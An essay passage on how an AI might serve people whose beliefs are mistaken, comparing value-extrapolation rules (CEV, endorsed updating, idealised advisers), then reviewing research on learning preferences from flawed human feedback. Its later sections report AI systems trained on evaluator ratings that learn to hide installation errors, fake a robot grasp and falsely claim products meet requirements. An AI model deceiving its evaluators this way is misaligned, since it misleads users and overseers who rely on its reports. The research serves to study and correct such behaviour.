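Suppose an AI shows each man his opponent's record, and this lowers each man's confidence that he will win only to 84 per cent. Under response modelling, the AI finds that both still want to duel. Under belief substitution, it gives both men the same probability that Smith will win, and at least one of them will then want to back down. If they are evenly matched, both will. If Smith is much better, he will still want the duel but Jones won't.

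With these numbers, one more percentage point of persuasion would end the duel under response modelling too. But the result doesn't depend on the men being so close to the threshold. If each valued winning at 4 instead of 1, he would need a chance above 55.6 per cent, and still no single probability would suit both. If argument then lowered each man's confidence by a fifth, from 85 to 68 per cent, each would still expect to gain 0.68 × 4 − 0.32 × 5 = 1.12 from the duel.

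Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society should stop it. They would have society follow a shared preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that matter, and they prove that under this rule society's credences must be a weighted combination of the members' credences. With equal weights, society would give Smith a 50 per cent chance of winning. An AI that didn't know who was the better shot could use that figure in place of a correct belief.

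Combining people's credences can give a badly wrong answer, however, even when they agree. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains few white balls, look at it and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and someone asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero counts as even). A person who drew a white ball will say 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10 per cent, any average of their credences is also 10 per cent. But an observer who considers why they said it can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is two and certainly even.

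*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection, that the rule about shared probabilities can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. CEV might escape this problem, since Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolated people to influence one another. In Mongin's example, each person would reach the observer's conclusion after hearing what the other had said, but a model that extrapolated each of them separately would miss that conclusion.

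### Judging the duel without knowing who would win

The AI may not need to know who is right to tell that a bet will leave people worse off overall. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts from a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Stiglitz was 90 per cent sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Wilson was 90 per cent sure that it didn't. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 on replacing the pillow. Each man expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the replacement.

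Brunnermeier and colleagues propose evaluating such choices under every weighted average of the beliefs that the people involved hold. An option is worse by their belief-neutral criterion if it gives less total welfare than the alternative under every one of these averages. If the AI counts the two men equally, the duel fails this test, because one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, for a total of −4 whoever wins. The AI can therefore reject the duel without judging their marksmanship.

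A second version doesn't require counting the men equally, which is itself a value judgement. An option is inefficient if, under each of the beliefs, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may include payments, which can differ between beliefs. If Smith's chance of winning is 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.10 to him and −4.10 to Jones, so Jones would pay Smith a little to call it off. Under this version, the duel is therefore inefficient only if the men can compensate each other.

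The criterion is neither response modelling nor belief substitution. It isn't response modelling because it disregards what people want given their own beliefs, and it is weaker than belief substitution because it never identifies the correct belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the planner already knows that some people's beliefs are distorted, and that it is often inconclusive. It would be inconclusive, for example, if Wilson had thought that the pillow was poisonous and that removing it would benefit the public by $100, because the bet would then have produced a net gain under his belief and a net loss under Stiglitz's.

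Martin's case is like the poisonous pillow. Enforcing doctrine benefits unbelievers enormously if his beliefs are correct but only harms them if theirs are, so the criterion can't rank the two policies. In such cases Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene. The criterion also can't help with Judith or Leo, because it detects losses caused by disagreements between people, not by one person's mistake. Nor can it detect losses from a false belief that everyone shares, since no one disagrees.

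Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test. A change passes only if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is at least one shared belief under which they would all still prefer it. This allows some deals between people who disagree. In one of their examples, an inventor is 90 per cent sure that her company will succeed but can't afford the risk of funding it. An investor puts the chance at only 30 per cent but considers the potential profit large enough to fund it. They would still make the deal if both put the chance at 30 per cent, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

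The duel fails this test because there is no single belief that would make both men want to fight if they shared it. But the test doesn't rank calling off the duel above fighting it, since both men do want to fight. The test is also more permissive in another way, because the shared belief need not lie anywhere between people's actual beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues argue that when people disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and they may all be. An AI with good evidence of its own could go further and use belief substitution, checking whether the deal is attractive given the correct belief.

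### Whose wishes gain weight

Response modelling gives an advantage to people who resist evidence. Suppose two villages, each with 100 people, want an AI to restore their own saint's shrine, and there is money for only one. The relics in both shrines are fake. In the first village, the evidence persuades 80 people, who lose interest in their shrine. In the second, where most people share Judith's view of faith, it persuades only 10. The AI then finds that 20 people want the first shrine restored and 90 want the second, so it restores the second. A community that wanted influence over such an AI would have a reason to teach its children never to revise their beliefs.

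Under belief substitution, stubbornness gives no such advantage. People whose factual beliefs already match the AI's gain, because the substitution leaves their wishes unchanged. People easily assume they will be in this group. A commenter in the 2012 discussion noticed that people who expected extrapolation to correct others also expected those others to end up sharing their own present values. The commenter asked whether they expected to lose as many of their own values, and whether they could name any. Few people could, because someone who expects a belief to turn out false hardly holds it.

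An AI might try to avoid favouring anyone by blending everyone's beliefs, but this is hard to do consistently. Mongin describes a theorem about an observer who follows the standard rules of rational choice and respects every unanimous strict preference, including spurious ones. Under fairly mild conditions, this observer must copy either a single person's credences or a single person's utilities. Refusing to act on spurious agreements avoids this problem, but not all problems like it.

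In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) considers a planner who adds up people's welfare, fears that all their beliefs are distorted, and looks for policies that will work well even if they are. In his model, she ends up adopting one individual's belief, although the rules allow her to blend several. She can end up blending beliefs if people want different things and some of them share at least one belief. Even then, she gives more weight to people who are more confident in their own view, meaning that they take fewer alternatives seriously. This is reasonable if their confidence reflects knowledge, but it would also favour Judith's village.

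These theorems apply to a planner who has only people's beliefs to work with. An AI that had examined the relics itself would not have to choose between the villagers' opinions, because it could replace them with its own view of the facts.

### Whether living people would recognise the result

Response modelling usually produces values close to what people want today, at least when the AI models only a short period of learning. Martin gets his enforcement, Judith gets her shrine, and both would recognise the world the AI made as the one they asked for. Leo would not, because the AI would be unwilling to help with the sailing lessons and couldn't explain why without doing the harm it had foreseen.

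Under belief substitution, how people see the result depends on whether they later find out that they were wrong. Fred opens box B and sees the diamond, and Ron gets better. Each can recognise the result as what he wanted, although he had asked for something else. Martin will never see for himself that there is no hell, so a tolerant society will look to him like a disaster for as long as he lives. An AI could count his distress among the consequences of its policy, and might then make changes more slowly or shield him from seeing some of them, but it would still be giving him a world he thinks is wrong.

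Smith and Jones would probably be angry if an AI called off their duel, since each would think the AI had denied him a victory. But the AI could explain its decision without convincing either man that he would have lost. Smith already believes that Jones is making a fatal mistake, and Jones believes the same of Smith, so each can see why a helper that cared about both would stop the duel.

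## Rules that combine the two

Belief substitution misses the love of birds that Helen would discover after losing her belief in the spirits, and an AI that uses response modelling keeps enforcing Martin's doctrine. An AI can use both operations, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules that combine them.

### Correcting the facts, then letting the person react

The simplest combination uses belief substitution for facts and response modelling for everything else. The AI gives a model of the person correct factual beliefs, lets the model think and feel as the person would, and reads off what it then wants. It picks the option that maximises

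Σ P*(s) × U*(a, s), summed over every s,

where P* stands for the correct credences, as before, and U* for the utilities the person would come to have after living with them. Yudkowsky's idea of inserting knowledge into someone's mind and then letting them think for a year is a version of this rule.

This rule answers the objection that belief substitution stops people's values from changing. Helen has time to fall in love with the birds. Ruth, whose family story turned out to be false, can work out what her community means to her, so the AI doesn't need to find a ready-made answer in her mind. Both stubborn Freds get box B, because neither has to be persuaded. The rule also fits Loeb's observation that we identify with our motivations more than with our cognitive habits, since every change in values comes from the person's own psychology.

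A belief that the AI inserts has to fit in with the person's other beliefs. Suppose Fred suspects that someone is faking the scans, and the AI makes him believe that the diamond is in box B without changing anything else. He now has a conviction he can't explain. He might decide that he has a gift for sensing diamonds, and that belief could affect what he wants. The AI can prevent this by also correcting what he believes about the forger, about who had access to the boxes, and so on. The more it corrects, the better his beliefs fit together, but the less the AI's model of him resembles Fred. A model given everything a superintelligent AI knows would hold more than any human brain could.

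The rule also counts every reaction to a true belief, including Leo's despair and the disgust of Gibbard's dinner guest.

### Counting only the changes a person approves of

Endorsed updating counts a change of mind only if the person approves of how it came about. The AI goes through the changes in its model one at a time and describes how each happened. If the person wouldn't want to change their mind in that way, the AI undoes the change and continues without it.

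CEV contains a rule of this kind in the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky explains that the AI would ask "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before asking what Fred's volition wants. In an example from LessWrong, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are doing it out of the goodness of their heart. If they could read a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind about the campaign.

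Endorsed updating gives the AI a reason to ignore the rotating spirals that hack the human brain, even though they would change a person's mind as reliably as any valid argument. It also helps with subtler influences, such as an AI winning you over by making three times as many claims for one side as for the other. If you learned it had done this, you would probably want to discount the influence of those claims. The sluggish Fred would presumably approve of giving each scan its full weight, so he asks for box B after two scans. The Fred who suspects forgery still gets box A, because he already reasons in a way he approves of. Endorsed updating can improve how people reason, but it never gives them a conclusion they haven't reached.

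The approval has to come before the change, because someone whom the spirals had reprogrammed might be delighted with the result. *On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), describes a harder case, in which a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would have the same effect on them might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards they would say it had shown them a better way to live.

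Carlsmith considers a test that might separate persuasion from manipulation, which is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message. The spirals fail this test if they could convince you of anything, while the novel passes because its content is what persuades people. But growing up somewhere also fails, since people become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would want an AI to delete their love of home.

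### Which self does the approving

If today's Judith decides which changes to approve, she will reject any that weaken her faith, and the AI will pay for the shrine. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that this problem could be widespread, because many people may be caught up in status games that make them want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Endorsed updating would then preserve opinions that people hold mainly for status.

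A wiser Judith might approve of more changes. But to model her, the AI must already know which changes would make Judith wiser. It could ask a still wiser Judith, but someone has to approve of the changes that produced her too. A similar difficulty, acknowledged on LessWrong, arises with giving the extrapolated person more self-control, which raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others.

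Yudkowsky tries to escape the regress by starting from the person as they are now. An AI can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, use your answer to model a slightly wiser you, ask that person for a better definition, and repeat. He uses the invented word "flongy" to show why the starting point matters. You can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, because you would have nowhere to begin.

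The same method works for approval. Let A₀ be the standards by which a person now approves of changes of mind, and A₁ the standards they would have after every change that A₀ allows. The further changes that A₁ allows lead to A₂, and so on. The process stops when a round leaves the standards unchanged. The AI tracks the growing distance from the present person and can trust later rounds less.

This avoids the circle, but a stable result needn't be a good one. Judith's standards are stable from the start because A₀ allows nothing that would change them. Carlsmith points out that self-approval is easy to produce, since anyone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

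The starting point can also affect the result. Imagine twins who differ only in that one approves of letting novels influence her and the other doesn't. The first reads the egoist novel and from then on listens only to appeals to her own interest. The second never reads it and remains an altruist. Both end up with stable standards. Yudkowsky accepts that different initial designs for CEV might likewise settle on different endpoints, each best by its own criterion. His response is "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. That may reassure someone who fears a disaster, but the twins still wouldn't know which result is right for people like them.

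For small choices, an AI could rely on what a person would want after reflection only when the details of that reflection make little difference. In an example from LessWrong, someone prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how the AI explained this, it could use something simpler, such as the topping they would pick if offered all three at once.

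### Letting distant wishes forbid more than they command

Another approach accepts that an extrapolation may go wrong and limits the damage. Yudkowsky took this approach in 2004 with a rule that distance weakens a wish for action faster than a wish for restraint. He also made the agreement a wish needs depend on the range of futures it would leave open. Avoiding a few specific futures should take little consensus, while steering humanity into a few specific ones should take a lot.

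He gave no numbers, so this example of how the rule could work uses invented ones. Suppose each step away from the present person halves the weight of a wish for the AI to do something, but reduces the weight of a wish for it to refrain by only a tenth.

| Steps from the present person | Weight of "do this" | Weight of "don't do this" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
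| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 |

If the AI ignored any wish with a weight below 0.25, it would follow commands from up to two steps away and prohibitions from up to thirteen. A mistake in a long extrapolation would then usually make the AI leave something undone.

This seems a sensible way to treat the smoker. If they are five steps from accepting the true risk, the AI gives their informed wish enough weight that it won't buy them cigarettes, but not enough that it hides the ones they already have. Many people would treat a friend much the same way.

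It works less well for Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B when he needs medicine A. If he is just as far from accepting the truth, the AI might give him neither. He would then stay ill, since refusing to act is safe only when the person is all right as they are.

People can also phrase a command as a prohibition. Martin could say that he wants the AI to do nothing except prevent heresy. Yudkowsky's point about ranges of futures helps with this case. A ban on heresy rules out nearly every future in which people think freely, so it should need as much agreement as a command. But the AI would need a way to measure ranges of futures, and Yudkowsky doesn't supply one.

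Yudkowsky had doubts about the proposal within two days of writing it. He thought he was confusing a pleasant society to live in with the first procedure for choosing one, and that these rules belonged mainly to the society. If every big change needed broad agreement, humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He noted that a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove, because removing it would itself take a compromise. He didn't abandon the idea entirely. Later in the same paper, he still tells the AI not to let nearer wishes interfere with "long-distance vetoes".

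### Asking an informed self for advice

Peter Railton, whose 1986 work de Font-Reaulx cites in discussing the smoker, asks instead what the idealised self would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, so milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows all about Lonnie's body and circumstances and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

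Lonnie-Plus is choosing a drink for Lonnie, not for himself. The same distinction matters for Shemmer's labourer, whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves difficult theorems. If an AI gave the labourer whatever his informed self wanted for himself, the labourer would receive a problem he couldn't understand. The informed self knows this, so as an adviser he has no reason to recommend it.

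Leo's case improves for the same reason. The informed Leo wants nothing for himself, but as an adviser he might tell the AI to help with the sailing, to refuse to help with the lawsuit, and to keep the reason secret.

However, the informed Leo may be too distressed to give good advice. Railton's requirement that the adviser make no cognitive errors doesn't solve this, because grieving over something true isn't a cognitive error. The AI could instead consult a Leo who learned the truth ten years ago and has recovered somewhat, or one who knows the truth but hasn't yet felt its full force. These two advisers might disagree about whether to tell the real Leo, and the designer would have to choose between them.

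An adviser might also look down on the person he advises. Sobel suggests that a fully informed self could see our ordinary lives much as we would see our lives after severe brain damage, and might think we would be better off dead. Few of us would want an AI to act on that advice.

Railton's rule doesn't specify how the AI should inform the adviser about disputed facts. The Fred who suspects forgery will advise his actual self to take box A if he has only seen more scans, but box B if he knows where the diamond is. The AI therefore still has to choose between response modelling and belief substitution when it creates the adviser.

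### Leaving the question to long deliberation

Instead of deciding in advance which changes of mind are good ones, a designer could let people work this out for themselves. This is one form of indirect normativity, which Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in a formula for the utility of a possible world w:

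U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a definition precise. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it, the designer mathematically models a single human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise U, which is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. The same post compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to calculate. Nobody needs to run the whole process, because the AI would estimate what the brain would conclude and revise its estimate as it learned more.

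Christiano explained the motive in a companion post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, where he argued that while humanity faces the threat of catastrophe, it makes sense to leave as much philosophy as possible to someone with more time. A person with centuries to think can hear arguments in several orders, look for missing ones and decide which influences to distrust, so the designer doesn't have to settle these things beforehand.

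A critic replies in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* that this safely outsources the extrapolation but doesn't explain how to do it. The critic would rather find out how human decision-making works, idealise it by its own criteria, and give the result to an AI. The description is fair, but outsourcing the work could be wise if we are likely to do it badly in a hurry.

The designer still has to choose the brain, the environment and the library, and the result depends heavily on these choices. If the brain belongs to the Fred who suspects forgery, and the environment contains scans but no boxes he can open, he will still be 91 per cent sure of box A after centuries of thought. A mind alone for that long might also become very strange. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to extrapolate people together, rather than as they would become "alone in a padded cell".

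Yudkowsky also worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would itself be a person, and that avoiding such simulations could bias the result. An AI that only estimated the brain's conclusions might avoid creating a person, but its estimates would be less reliable. Christiano doesn't consider his proposal an adequate solution. He claims only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

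Real people could do the deliberating instead. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", with the AI providing emergency help in the meantime. Because people would actually respond to the arguments, the AI couldn't misjudge their responses, and they would recognise the result as their own decision. But real people can't start again if the discussion goes badly, and they might not finish in time for the smoker, who needs an answer this year.

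### Whether any idealisation is privileged

Carlsmith argues that none of these rules reveals what a person truly values. If one did, choosing among them would be easier. He examines the view, once roughly his own best guess, that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of maximising paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. An engineer could make Clippy cleverer and check that the goal had not changed. He assumes that people have no such place in their minds, only a tangle of wishes, beliefs and habits. An idealisation has to turn this tangle into consistent values, with no independent record to check the result against. So something else must make one idealisation the right one.

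Full information is Carlsmith's most promising candidate, because facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. It would correct mistakes about means, but if facts can't tell you how to weigh two things you value for their own sake, having all the facts won't help with that. A version of Carlsmith who knew everything might also need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines this "galaxy Joe" recommending a universe of tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human could understand, and warning that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe may have recognized something precious, or his values may simply have become alien.

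You could use your present attitudes to choose the idealisation, but they may conflict about how to reflect as much as about anything else. Treating them as final would also mean that you could never be mistaken about how to reflect. Using your idealised attitudes instead brings back the regress, because you would already need an idealisation to know what they are. If ten copies of you should think for a thousand years, it is hard to explain why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

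Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, and can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self.

A moral realist would deny that values depend on anyone's attitudes. Others may hope that different idealisations converge. Carlsmith grants that they might, at least in part, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch observes that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of people's actual responses.

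For Fred and Ron, the argument changes little. Where the diamond is and which medicine works don't depend on their attitudes, so an AI can correct these beliefs without claiming to know their true selves. The argument matters more for Helen's months of reading, the twins' standards, Leo's adviser and the library in Christiano's simulation, where a designer can't defend any choice as neutral.

An AI that serves one person could ask which rule they prefer. Someone might want corrected facts about medicine, an adviser to decide whether to pass on bad news, and no influence from novels. People with firm convictions have more to lose from long deliberation than undecided people do, and might reasonably refuse it. Anyone's choice of rule could still be mistaken, so people should be able to change theirs. Martin's choice of rule would give unbelievers no reason to live under his doctrine.

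If a person hasn't chosen a rule, the AI could try several and see whether they give the same answer. Most would probably lead it to keep Helen's marsh, either for its birds or for its flood protection. The results differ for Leo's sailing lessons, which would be cancelled under the first rule but which his adviser might keep. When the results differ, the AI has a good reason to prefer an option it can undo later. Leo can give up sailing next year, but he can't forget what he did once someone has told him.

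## AI systems that learn from people with mistaken beliefs

Researchers already train AI systems to learn from people's choices and ratings what they want, and either can be based on a false belief. Several methods try to allow for this. Each has to use either belief substitution or response modelling, although the researchers who developed them don't use those terms.

### Inferring preferences and false beliefs together

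Early work on inverse reinforcement learning usually treated people's mistakes as random noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) objected that real mistakes are systematic. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumes errors are random could correctly predict that this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

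Evans and colleagues describe a person by their utilities U, their beliefs p about the world, how reliably they pick the best option (α), how steeply they discount later rewards (k), and whether they foresee their own discounting (Y). The probability that the person takes an action is proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility according to the person's own beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value.

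This kind of discounting makes people change their minds as time passes. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum, but then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

The system observes what someone does and uses Bayes' rule to infer all five things at once:

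P(U, p, α, k, Y | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, α, k, Y) × P(U, p, α, k, Y).

In the paper's main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. The system can use temptation to explain both routes. Alice wanted to eat at the café when she set out and didn't foresee how the doughnuts would affect her, whereas Beth foresaw that they would tempt her.

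If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. Suppose it is 50 per cent likely that she loves noodles and, independently, 50 per cent likely that she thinks the shop is open. If both are true, she takes this route 80 per cent of the time; otherwise, she takes it 10 per cent of the time. After observing her take it, the system should assign a probability of 82 per cent to her loving noodles. If it then learns that she knew the shop was closed, that probability falls back to 50 per cent, even though her route is the same.

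Evans and colleagues stop once they have inferred the preferences. An AI would be using belief substitution if it combined Beth's inferred utilities with its own knowledge that the shop is closed and booked her a table at another noodle shop.

Alice's case is more complicated, because one of her false beliefs is about herself. She expects her later self to weigh the café and the doughnuts as she does now. If an AI corrected only that belief, Alice would plan as Beth does and take the long way round, though doughnuts would tempt her as much as before. But the AI has to use the wishes she has at the start of the walk. If it used the wishes she has outside the doughnut shop, it would buy her a doughnut even after correcting her beliefs.

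To test the model, the researchers compared its conclusions with those of people who saw the same routes. In the first experiment, they told 120 people that the diner knew all the facts and showed them two earlier trips to the café. These people found temptation the most plausible explanation of both routes. In the second, 71 people explained one of the routes in their own words, without knowing what the diner believed. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for these people and the model, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranking above temptation in both cases.

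In the last experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54 per cent of them thought the diner preferred the café. The model gave this preference a probability of 59 per cent, while a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The two percentages are close, but the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. With a margin of error of 7 points, the human judges may also have been evenly split.

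The diners were also invented, so nobody could ask them what they preferred. Agreement with human judges shows that the model makes assumptions similar to ours, which is useful because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, these assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour alone. But they may still be wrong, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

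### Ratings of what the evaluator believes happened

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the chatbot's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works well if evaluators can tell what the chatbot did.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. They wanted the robot to grasp the ball and thought it had. The training process recorded only that they liked what the hand did, so it rewarded the wrong behaviour.

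Lang and other colleagues had analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AI Deceives You* (2024). As Lang and Forré summarise it, an evaluator sees only part of what happened, so the rating is an expected value based on the evaluator's own credences.

Suppose an AI tries to install software and the evaluator sees a log of any errors. A working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. When the log is clean, the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that the installation worked and gives it a 9. An AI that fails and leaves the error in the log scores 0, but one that fails and hides the error scores 9. If the training process assigns that 9 to what the AI actually did, the AI learns to hide errors.

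The 2024 paper describes two results of such training. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, the AI spends effort on making a good impression that would be better spent on the task. Both can happen even when the evaluator has good values and reasons well. The evaluator is in Fred's position before anyone opens the boxes, and an AI that learns from the evaluator's approval of box A learns to deliver empty boxes.

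### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If the AI's designers knew what the evaluator believed, they could treat each rating as a judgment of what the evaluator thought the AI did, rather than what it actually did. In the robot hand example, a good rating would then count in favour of grasping the ball. Lang and Forré work out when this is enough to infer what the evaluator values.

They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw. Let λ be the list of features that the behaviour really has, ε the list that the evaluator believes it has, and R the weight that the evaluator puts on each feature. Then

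rating = ε · R, and true value = λ · R,

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The system knows the ratings, λ and ε, and has to find R.

In one of their examples, an evaluator of computer code cares about four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The table uses their feature lists, in that order, with invented weights of −5, −2, 1 and 3. The evaluator misses the vulnerability in the fourth piece of code but notices the one in the fifth.

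| Code | Actual features | Features the evaluator sees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −2 |

Suppose the system has only the first four ratings. If it ignores the evaluator's beliefs and attributes the ratings to the actual features, it infers that vulnerabilities have a weight of 0 and so do no harm. If it takes the beliefs into account, it finds the other three weights but can't determine the weight on vulnerabilities, because the evaluator never thought a vulnerability was present. Any weight fits the ratings, even a positive one that would reward insecure code, but the system can at least detect that the ratings leave this weight undetermined.

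The fifth rating solves the problem because the evaluator sees the fourth and fifth pieces of code as identical except for the vulnerability, so the vulnerability's weight is −2 − 3 = −5. The system can then infer that the fourth piece is really worth −2, although the evaluator rated it 3. A system that ignored the evaluator's beliefs would have two pieces of code with the same features but different ratings, and a least-squares fit would give the vulnerability a weight of −2.5.

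In general, the system can recover the true value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's actual feature list is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator has believed:

λ(behaviour) = z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + … + zₙεₙ.

The behaviour's true value is then the same weighted sum of the ratings. If the system knows nothing about R in advance, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It can hold even when the evaluator is wrong. A harmless piece of code that the evaluator mistakenly thought was vulnerable would have been just as informative as the fifth, as long as the system knew about the mistake.

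Prior knowledge about people's values can replace some of the ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, the system learns a child's taste in stories from four ratings. Three are enough if the system starts from the assumption that a child likes scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons. If that assumption is false for a particular child, the system gets the child's values wrong, and no one can detect the error from the three ratings.

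This method is belief substitution because it keeps the evaluator's R and replaces ε with λ. The system therefore has to know the actual features, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. Lang and Forré mention the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, to show how capable such a system might need to be.

The method also corrects only false beliefs about which features are present. Suppose an evaluator gives lower scores to code that has explanatory comments because they wrongly think comments slow a program down. They see the comments, so ε and λ agree, and the mistake enters R as a dislike of comments. To remove the mistake, the system would have to represent why the evaluator dislikes comments, as de Font-Reaulx recommends.

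Nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes, but Lang and Forré show that a less exact model can be enough. It must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and satisfy the same condition on feature lists. They suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the list of features, because other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in that activity.

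The AI model must then also represent what the evaluator believes, including what they overlook. Lang and Forré have three ideas for this:

- If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, give the model just what the evaluator saw.
- Instruct the model to think about the input like a typical human evaluator, or train it to do so.
- Use an earlier, less capable version of the model, which might have the same blind spots.

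They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and leave it for others to test. A model told to imitate an evaluator may write what the evaluator would while its internal activity still reflects its own knowledge. An earlier version of a model might also have very different blind spots from a person's. And if people compare outputs instead of scoring them, as they often do, the guarantee of recovering their values no longer holds for typical AI models.

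### Asking again after the outcome

An evaluator can see everything an AI does and still misjudge the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study chatbots that advise people on what to buy. A customer who rates a chatbot right after the conversation is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. They propose collecting the rating after the rater has seen the outcome. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) because a model simulates the outcome, so nobody has to experience it.

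In the main experiments, the chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. The customer needed something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the features of three products only by asking the chatbot. After the customer chose a product or decided to buy nothing, the same model simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons each for shopping, restaurants and online courses.

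They scored each decision separately by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the cheapest 8K television cost $1,438 and another cost $1,860, so buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set with no specified resolution and claimed that it was 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

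With one training method, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for true utility. Its customers would have been better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, true utility was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation's errors do limited harm because those errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

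The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
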